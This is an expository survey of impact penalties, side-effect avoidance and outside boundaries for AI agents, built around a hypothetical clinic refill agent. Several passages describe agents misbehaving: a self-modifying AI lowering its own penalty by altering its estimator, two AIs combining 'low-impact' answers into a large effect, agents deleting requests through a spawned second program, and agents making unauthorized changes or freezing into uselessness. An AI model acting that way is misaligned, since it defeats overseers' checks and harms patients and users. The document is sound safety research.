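Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Depending on the world, the program could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The program earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a separate score, hidden from the program, that subtracted 2 points for the side effect. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67.

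| Version | Side effects it failed to avoid |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, planning ahead with a perfect simulator | None |
| AUP without a simulator | Off-switch |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP counting only losses of ability | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |

Five random goals were enough to avoid side effects, so the designers didn't need to guess the right goal. But the table is weaker evidence for attainable utility over relative reachability than it seems, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

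Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures, averaging 20 runs for each. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0. In the sushi world, a program with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with a starting-state baseline. In the vase world, a program with no penalty scored 0.98, but most penalties with an inaction baseline made the program put the vase back. A badly designed penalty was therefore worse than none in two of the three main worlds. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three.

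Krakovna and colleagues ran these experiments under conditions that strongly favored the method. In each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. They also used a perfect model of what would happen if the program did nothing. The results are good evidence that a suitable weight existed in these worlds, but not that designers could find one without already knowing how to score side effects.

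*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. A program moves around the grid to complete a task, and one careless step can set off changes that spread for a long time. The levels are randomly generated and contain many possible side effects instead of one.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one random auxiliary goal, because learning dozens would have taken far too much data in worlds as large as SafeLife's. With AUP, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This answered the objection that AUP could work only in toy worlds with a handful of squares. Unlike a clinic, though, SafeLife is a game with fixed rules that a program can replay as often as it needs.

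### Acting through a second agent

A penalty on one system may miss what other systems do for it. Suppose the refill agent launches a second program, which clears the queue by deleting requests. A stepwise baseline penalizes the refill agent for the launch but not for the deletions, because after the launch they happen whether or not the agent acts. Simulating the future at the moment of launch would count the deletions if the refill agent's model predicts them.

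Attainable utility has a further gap because it measures only what the first system could achieve. A second program could change a great deal in the world and barely affect the measure, as long as it left the first system's abilities roughly unchanged.

Small effects can also add up without any system launching another. If the agents of 1,000 clinics each moved one small order to the same supplier, no single order would noticeably change the market, but together they might cause a shortage. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this risk and suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch for one problem.

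"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes deliberately combining two AIs that each count as low impact to produce a large effect. Each AI calculates one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser misses and its own answer changes nothing. Both can therefore give the correct coordinate without incurring a penalty for high impact, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Two systems could cause a disaster in the same way, without either system's penalty counting it.

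### A weight that is too low or too high

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight, which should make the system too cautious at first, and lowering it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of safe weights may be very narrow or may not exist. The designers could lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next step could take it straight to dangerous behaviour. The same thing happens on a small scale in the vase example, where the robot with the crude measure goes directly from standing still to breaking the vase.

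In Turner and colleagues' experiments, AUP never reached its goal square when the penalty's weight, *λ*, was above 1. Reaching the square ended the run, so the program could no longer earn anything on any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equalled the whole scale, and the total reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*, which is negative when *λ* is above 1.

Better predictions can make this freezing worse. A robot that could forecast the weather in detail might find that every step it takes changes next month's storms. It would be penalized for all of these changes unless it stood still. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities partly solves this, since most such changes are as likely to help as to harm. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach but knew of no one who had turned it into a working method.

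Adjusting the weight of an impact penalty can't fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose software is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The software chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. With a higher weight, it shuts the plant down, and with a lower one, it keeps running the toxic reaction. The designers could penalize toxic waste more heavily, but then they would have to list the bad effects, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

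### Errors in the system's own predictions

An impact penalty computed inside the system covers only the effects the system predicts. Suppose the robot mistakes the vase for a plastic one and estimates the shift as 0.1 instead of 0.6. At a weight of 1, breaking the vase now scores 0.90 and walking round it scores 0.85, so the robot breaks it. The weight was well within the safe range, and only the prediction was wrong. The refill agent could likewise predict almost no impact from deleting a request that looks like a duplicate, delete it, and leave a patient without her pills.

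Turner and colleagues' off-switch test contains a milder version of this error. AUP without a simulator measured effects only one step ahead, so it undercounted the later effects of disabling the switch. The version with a simulator passed, but no perfect simulator of a hospital exists.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates *R* from its own probability estimates. If the programmers define those estimates as the output of a certain component, an AI that can modify itself could lower its penalty by altering that component. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions stayed that way. Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this reply fully reassuring, and it assumes that the commitment was sound to begin with.

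### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents now cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A fixed program compared every change an agent made with a list of what the user had authorized. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages match. An agent that picks one without asking has made an unauthorized change.

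The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, and without those requests the rate for successful runs was 4.1%. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced several of the 11 models, so the ranking matters less than the finding that agents with similar success rates can differ widely in their side effects.

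A policy of confirming before acting reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising the weight on an impact penalty involves much the same trade-off.

Some developers now penalize side effects while they train such agents, using code that checks what actually changed. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, built 544 simulated environments with 1,697 tasks. For each task, their code records which changes the agent should make. It then compares the environment before and after the agent's work and calculates:

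reward = *m* / (*n* + *U*)

Here *n* is the number of required changes, *m* is the number the agent made correctly, and *U* is the size of any unintended changes. If the task is to update Alice's address and the agent also changes Bob's, the reward is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the agent updates Alice's address but also deletes an unrelated record with nine fields, the reward is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

This method closely resembles an impact penalty with a starting-state baseline. That baseline causes few problems here because nobody else changes the simulated records during this stage of training. The method counts only changes that remain at the end, so the agent can also undo mistakes. An agent that deletes a file and restores it receives no penalty, even though someone in a real office might have needed the file in between.

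The code needs a correct answer for every task, and the requests in a clinic's refill queue don't come with one. Developers have to hope that an agent trained this way stays careful on new tasks. Fei and colleagues' main results measure task success, such as 91% on a customer-service benchmark, so they don't show how much the penalty itself reduced side effects.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes particular actions instead of measuring change. Fixed rules subtract reward whenever an agent takes a listed action, such as running a destructive command. In tests with a small model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so this test can't show whether a more capable agent would complete fewer tasks under the penalty.

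Li and Shi also reproduced the freezing problem. When they trained agents with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They recommend penalizing harmful actions, rewarding the safe alternative, and never penalizing a lack of progress. The drawback is that someone again has to list the harmful actions.

### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

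*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of AUP for language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several "overseers", which can be smaller models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores across overseers. A harmful action therefore gets a larger penalty if several overseers score it differently from the baseline.

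Their method also adjusts the weight as the agent works:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

The loss *ℓ* measures the harm from the last action, *α* is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and *η* is the size of each adjustment. With *α* = 0.10 and *η* = 0.1, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, which holds the long-run rate at about one in ten.

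They tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

| | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
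| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method kept violations fairly close to the target, and a loose target did not reduce reward. But the baseline in each scene was the action with the fewest violations, as labelled by separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that played. The method therefore started with good information about which actions were harmful, and it received feedback after each step on whether it had caused harm, whereas a clinic may not learn for months that a renewal hurt someone. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to rare catastrophes, since the weight rises only after something has gone wrong.

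### Who computes the penalty

Although all these methods subtract something for unwanted effects or actions, they differ in how much they rely on the system's own judgment.

| | What computes the penalty | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | The designers' code | Records before and after the task |
| Li and Shi | The designers' code | The action and the state just before it |
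| Overman and Bayati | Separate models | Their opinions of each proposed action |
| Turner and colleagues | The program being trained | Its learned estimates, sometimes with a simulator |
| Armstrong and Levinstein | The AI itself | Its own predictions about the whole world |

If the designers' code computes the penalty, the agent can't reduce it by making a bad prediction. The code can still be wrong, but an engineer can read it and rerun it on the same records. Using a separate model to compute the penalty is less dependable because that model can share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both.

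However, the code can count only what someone has arranged to record. It can detect that the refill agent deleted a request, but not that a patient will have a stroke three weeks later because she missed her pills. Penalizing the agent for the stroke would require predicting it, and the agent, which has read her messages, may be the only system in the clinic with enough information to do so. The 2026 training methods avoid much of this prediction problem by giving up the original aim of covering effects that nobody thought to record.

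## Choosing between an outside boundary and a computed penalty

A clinic can forbid its refill agent to change doses, or it can allow changes and subtract points from the agent's reward for each one. If the agent lost 1,000 points for every changed dose and could never gain more than 20 by changing one, it would behave as if the clinic had banned changes. A boundary and an impact penalty can therefore produce the same behaviour. The more important differences are who knows how harmful an act is, who measures the harm, and what happens when they get it wrong.

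### When a limit and a penalty give the same result

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a general version of this equivalence. Designers who want a limit look for the policy *π* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that solves this problem:

maximize *V*<sub>0</sub>(*π*) subject to *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*π*) ≥ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> for every requirement *i*

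*V*<sub>0</sub> is the total reward the program can expect from its task, *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is how well the policy meets requirement *i*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the level the designers demand. Designers who prefer a penalty drop the limits and maximize a weighted sum:

*V*<sub>0</sub>(*π*) + the sum over *i* of *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*π*) − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

For an impact penalty, *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the negative of the expected impact, so a lower impact gives a higher score. The proof assumes that all rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets every requirement with some margin. Under these assumptions, some set of weights makes the best weighted score equal to the best score under the limits.

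Suppose the refill agent can work fast, clearing 100 requests a day with four stray edits to patients' records, or carefully, clearing 60 requests with one stray edit. The clinic allows an average of two stray edits a day. The best policy is to work fast on a third of the days, which clears about 73 requests a day on average. The matching penalty weight is about 13.3 requests per stray edit, because fast work clears 40 more requests a day and makes three more stray edits.

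The limits in this theorem apply to averages, so an agent can meet them and still make a stray edit on any given day. A total ban on changing doses is stricter, and the theorem doesn't directly cover it. The theorem requires a policy that stays below the limit, and no policy can make fewer than zero forbidden changes. A very large penalty can still have the same effect as a ban in simple cases, like the one with 1,000 points.

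Even when the theorem applies, the right weight doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. At a weight of 13.3, fast and careful work score the same, so the agent could work fast every day and break the limit. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed weights reliably make it do this. If all three regions carry the same weight, every route scores the same, and if they don't, the robot favours some regions too much. They solve this by continually adjusting the weights while the robot works.

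The equivalence can also fail when designers don't know exactly how the world works and want the limit to hold under every plausible model of it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the two problems have different best scores unless there is no uncertainty.

### Why a stated limit is easier to check

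Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that finding the weight that matches a given limit is "not trivial". In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this makes fixed penalties a poor default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights tested brought the average within a percentage point of that target. A method that adjusts the weight during training succeeded with 15 of 20 settings. It also reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

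They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. But each attempt can mean training the whole model again, and for some problems no weight works. They give this example, in which *x* can be anything from 0 to π/2:

minimize cos *x* subject to sin *x* ≤ *ε*

If *ε* is 0.5, the answer is *x* = π/6. Minimizing cos *x* + *c* sin *x* never gives that answer, whatever the weight *c*. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is much more cautious than the limit requires.

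A stated limit also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If an engineer at the clinic raises the permitted average from two stray edits a day to three, anyone who reads the settings can see that the rule is looser. Lowering the penalty weight from 13.5 to 13 would increase the agent's stray edits from one a day to four, but the change looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold, such as a wish for shorter messages. They also warn that a model can stay within a limit during training and break it on new cases, which is another reason to build a ban on dose changes into the agent's tools.

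### When a fixed quantity is better than a price

Economists have studied a similar choice in the regulation of firms. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator should order a factory to keep its air at a certain level of cleanliness or charge it for pollution. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, either method can produce the same result. If the regulator is unsure of the factory's costs, an order fixes the air quality but may be too expensive to meet, while a charge limits the cost of each improvement but leaves the air quality uncertain. The advantage of the price is approximately:

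Δ = *σ*²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + *σ*²/(2*C*″)

Here *σ*² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of clean air, and *C*″ is how fast that cost rises. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each unit helps less than the last. If *σ*² is 4, *C*″ is 1 and *B*″ is −0.5, then Δ is −1 + 2 = 1, and the price is better. If *B*″ is −3 instead, Δ is −6 + 2 = −4, and the fixed quantity is better.

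A fixed quantity is better when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs, as they do near a dangerous threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. The organizers could offer a price per flight, but if they guessed too low, too few planes might come.

For the refill agent, a computed penalty is reasonable for stray edits to patients' contact details, since the tenth edit probably does about as much damage as the first. A fixed limit is better for the dose of a blood thinner, because a small further increase could cause serious bleeding.

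Weitzman also noted that checking whether someone has met a standard can be much cheaper than measuring exactly how much they did. It is hard to measure what seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Rules about acts, such as the ban on changing a dose, have the same advantage.

Weitzman's firms differ from AI systems in two ways. A firm knows its own costs and responds to a price because it wants profit, whereas an AI agent responds only as well as it was trained to. Weitzman also assumed that the regulator could measure what the firm produced. An AI system that computes its own impact penalty is more like a factory that pays a pollution charge on whatever emissions it reports, with no inspector to check.

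### Liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for the accidents they cause with requiring precautions in advance. The choice depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

The formal version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that a party facing liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize:

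*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

An accident has probability *p*(*x*) and causes harm *h*. The victim sues with probability *q*, and the party responsible can pay no more than its assets, *y*. If an accident would cause $1 million of harm, the party has $200,000 in assets, and victims sue half the time, the party takes only as much care as if the harm were $100,000.

Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator in this model can't tell which parties are riskier, so it sets one standard for everybody. That standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Using regulation and liability together is often best, because the regulator can set a lower minimum if liability leads the riskier parties to do more. If lawsuits are too rare or the parties too poor, liability adds nothing to the standard.

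An AI system that underestimates its own impact resembles a firm that victims rarely sue. If it estimates a harm of 6 as 3, it is as careful as a firm that expects to pay for half the damage. Shavell also found that the case for regulation is stronger when parties underestimate a danger the regulator knows about. According to the abstract of its 1983 working-paper version, his 1984 article concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. Prescribing would be one of these activities.

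One weakness of an impact penalty, compared with liability, is that the AI system estimates damage alone and in advance, whereas a court assesses it after it has happened, using evidence from both sides. The company that sells the system can still be sued, so a state can combine a boundary for the system with liability for the company.

In both theories, the best argument for a computed penalty is that the agent may know things about the patient that the regulator doesn't, because it may have read the patient's messages. That knowledge is useful even if the agent isn't reliable enough to set its own limits.

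### Three plans for the refill agent

Suppose the refill agent is choosing among three plans. It could renew one patient's blood-pressure drug, which is on the formulary. It could renew her prescription and also switch her to another drug, but the switch is outside its scope. Or it could renew every clinic patient's prescriptions at once. Each renewal would be in scope, but some patients have stopped taking their drugs or need a blood test, and the staff couldn't correct hundreds of mistakes in time.

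| Plan | Benefit | True impact | In scope? | Benefit minus impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew one listed drug | 10 | 1 | Yes | 9 |
| Renew and switch the drug | 14 | 6 | No | 8 |
| Renew for every patient | 20 | 15 | Yes | 5 |

With a penalty weight of 1 and correct estimates, the agent chooses the single renewal. If it underestimates the switch's impact as 3, the switch scores 11 and the agent chooses that instead. A boundary prevents the switch whatever the agent estimates, but without a penalty the agent can still choose the mass renewal, which has the largest benefit.

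Combining the boundary with a penalty solves both problems as long as the agent correctly estimates the impact of the mass renewal. If it estimates 7.5 instead of 15, the mass renewal scores 12.5 and the agent chooses it. A volume cap, such as 20 renewals an hour, still prevents the mass renewal because a counter outside the agent enforces the cap.

| Controls | Correct estimates | Switch estimated at 3 | Switch at 3 and mass renewal at 7.5 |
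|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One renewal | Switch | Mass renewal |
| Boundary | Mass renewal | Mass renewal | Mass renewal |
| Boundary and penalty | One renewal | One renewal | Mass renewal |
| Boundary and volume cap | One renewal | One renewal | One renewal |

Any weight between 2 and 10 would make the agent choose the single renewal despite both errors, so a defender of penalties could fairly reply that the designers chose too low a weight. But the designers would have to suspect the errors to know they needed a higher weight. If the agent estimated the switch at 1, the same as an ordinary renewal, no weight would help, because the penalty would reduce both scores equally.

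The boundary can be wrong too. Suppose the patient's current drug is giving her a bad cough and the switch has a true impact of only 2. The switch would then be worth 12, and a boundary that limits her to a renewal worth 9 leaves her worse off. Escalating the case recovers most of that loss if a clinician is available soon. The cap could also be too low on the day a nearby clinic closes and its patients all need refills. Someone at the agent's clinic, but not the agent itself, should be able to raise the cap for a day.

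Practice acts rarely need to address mass renewal of prescriptions, because a pharmacist who checks each one can complete only so many in a day. Software removes that limit, so a state that copies a pharmacist's scope into an AI agreement should add a limit on volume, even if the human version has none.

### Influence through people who act on advice

An agent can stay within its scope and still cause changes outside it. Suppose the refill agent tells the patient that her tablets may be causing her cough and that she could ask her doctor about another drug. If she asks and the doctor prescribes one, the agent has helped cause a switch it had no authority to make.

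This is usually a good outcome, because the doctor examined her and made the decision. A pharmacist might well have given the same advice. The boundary protects the patient much less if she simply stops taking her tablets, or if the doctor asks the same AI model for a second opinion and gets the same mistake, because no independent person checks the advice.

An impact penalty that counted everything people do after hearing the advice would also discourage good advice. If the agent persuaded 1,000 patients to take their drugs regularly, it would do a great deal of good but receive a large penalty for its impact.

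For advice, checking what happens to people afterwards is more useful. The clinic could call a random sample of patients a month later and have a clinician review the case of anyone who had stopped a drug. It could also compare them with patients who used the ordinary refill line, since some people stop taking their drugs whatever anyone tells them. The clinic would find some of the harm only after it had happened, so it should begin with few patients and low-risk drugs.

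### One error in many copies

Suppose 1,000 pharmacists each serve 100 patients, and each has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding the guidance on a particular drug. On average, ten of them misunderstand it, putting 1,000 patients at risk. If instead one AI model serves all 100,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the guidance, the average number of patients at risk is still 1,000, but there is a 1% chance that all 100,000 are at risk together.

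If every injury were equally bad and hospitals had unlimited beds, the two arrangements would be equally harmful on average. But hospitals fill up and pharmacies run out of replacement drugs, so 100,000 mistakes at once are worse than the same number spread over a century. However, engineers can correct every copy of the model at once.

Weitzman's analysis of many producers suggests why this matters for the choice of control. If the producers' costs are independent, the first term in the formula for Δ is divided by the number of producers, because unexpected changes in their costs partly cancel out. In the earlier example with a Δ of −4, ten independent producers would give −0.6 + 2 = 1.4, making the price the better choice. If their costs always move together, Δ stays at −4, as if there were only one producer.

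Copies of one model are closer to the single producer, at least in their mistakes. Errors that come from their shared training won't average out across the impact estimates of a million agents. This strengthens the case for outside limits on volume, gradual release and checks that don't depend on the same model.

A cap for each clinic isn't enough if thousands of clinics use the same agent. With a cap of 20 renewals an hour each, 5,000 clinics could still send out 100,000 mistaken renewals in one hour. The company or the state would also need to limit the total, at least in the first weeks after an update.

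### Systems with no natural domain

A prescription-refill agent has an obvious domain, but a general-purpose assistant may help the same person with a prescription, a tax form and a divorce in one afternoon. Reid and colleagues write that an organization can either tightly restrict what its agent does on the open internet or run a general-purpose agent and depend on governance shared among many bodies. They warn that failures on the open internet can appear at the scale of whole populations.

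A fixed scope works for a company that needs an agent for one job. It would defeat the purpose of a general assistant, whose users want help with tasks that its developer never listed. A computed penalty needs no list of subjects, but the system has to estimate far more kinds of effects, and designers can test its estimates on only a small fraction of them.

It is more practical to draw the boundary around consequential acts than around subjects. The developer could require the user's approval before the assistant spends more than $100, deletes files it didn't create, or sends a message to more than 20 people. A program can check these conditions whether the conversation is about medicine or holidays. They also cover some harms nobody foresaw, since many unexpected plans still require spending money or messaging strangers.

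A clinic, bank or court that lets the assistant into its own systems can add a narrower scope there. The same model could renew prescriptions at one clinic and have read-only access at another. This resembles how hospitals grant privileges to doctors, and it means the developer does not have to write a single scope that covers every use. But it offers no protection when the assistant only gives advice, because advice does not pass through these controls.

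### Whitelists and locked features

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also developed methods that combine an outside boundary with the system's own predictions. One method whitelists changes to the world instead of actions. The clinic could allow a request's status to change from "waiting" to "renewed" but not from "waiting" to "deleted". The agent may then use any method that causes only permitted changes. An outsider writes this rule about outcomes, so the system does not have to judge how much each change matters. The whitelist should apply only to changes the agent causes, so that the agent has no reason to block changes a doctor makes.

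No whitelist will be complete, so the agent also needs a rule for everything else. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into three groups. The agent may change free features, may not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of these. It works out which features could affect its best route, given the user's possible preferences, and ignores the rest. It never needs to ask about a third box or an outside door, because no good route would disturb them.

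The robot then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose the refill agent has a safe plan worth 4, a plan worth 10 that would change the pharmacy on a patient's record, and a plan worth 6 that would change her phone number. The agent may ask about only one of these changes. It asks about the pharmacy, because then it could miss the plan worth 6 and lose only 2, whereas if it asked about the phone number, it could miss the plan worth 10 and lose 6.

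Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated grids, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want to keep clean. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time. Careful selection helped most when the robot could ask about a moderate number of carpets. When it could ask about only a few, a simpler, greedy method often did as well, and when it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked.

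They also considered features the robot may change temporarily, such as a door it has to close before it finishes. This rule lets the robot clean up after itself without giving it a reason to undo the task. The same rule would be unsafe for a prescription, because a patient could collect the wrong drug before the agent changed the record back.

The method resembles the behavior of a careful new employee, and it puts the burden of proof where a practice act does. However, it assumes that the agent knows exactly which features each action will change. If the agent doesn't realize that closing a request also cancels the patient's reminder, it won't ask about the reminder. It also can't lock a feature that nobody included in its model of the world. The default protects much better against uncertainty about what the user wants than against ignorance of what an action does.

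*Minimax-Regret Querying* mostly assumes that the agent already has some safe plan. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that would disturb something on every route. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before finding a permitted route or proving that none exists. This approach would suit an agent that has to decide whether to continue or escalate.

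According to the notice for a Cambridge talk, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, the 2018 method applies only to worlds that designers can divide into separate features with distinct values, and the human feedback it needs probably won't scale well. This objection is stronger for a general assistant than for a clinic, where patient records consist of separate fields. Even in a clinic, frequent questions would tire the staff, so the clinic should turn common answers into written rules and have the agent ask only about new cases.

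### Matching the instrument to the harm

Most real systems will need several of these controls, because one agent can cause several kinds of harm. A clinic could block dose changes, cap renewals and train the agent to avoid stray edits.

| Harm | Best main instrument | Where it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A serious harm from an act that is easy to define, such as changing a dose | A boundary that a program outside the agent enforces | The act may occasionally be right, so someone has to handle escalated cases |
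| Too many permitted acts, such as renewing for every patient | A volume cap for each user and for the whole system | Real demand can exceed the cap |
| Small, frequent side effects that records capture, such as stray edits | A penalty during training, computed by the designers' code | The agent may behave differently on new tasks |
| Changes that some users want and others don't | Locked features and a question to the user | The agent may not know what its action will change |
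| Unlisted effects that only the agent could foresee | The agent's own impact estimate, as a reason to stop or escalate | The agent may underestimate the impact |
| Harm through people who follow advice | Outside checks on what happens to them, with liability for the company | Some people suffer harm before anyone detects it |
| The same mistake in many copies | Gradual release, independent checks and a way to suspend every copy | Nobody can suspend copies outside the company's control |
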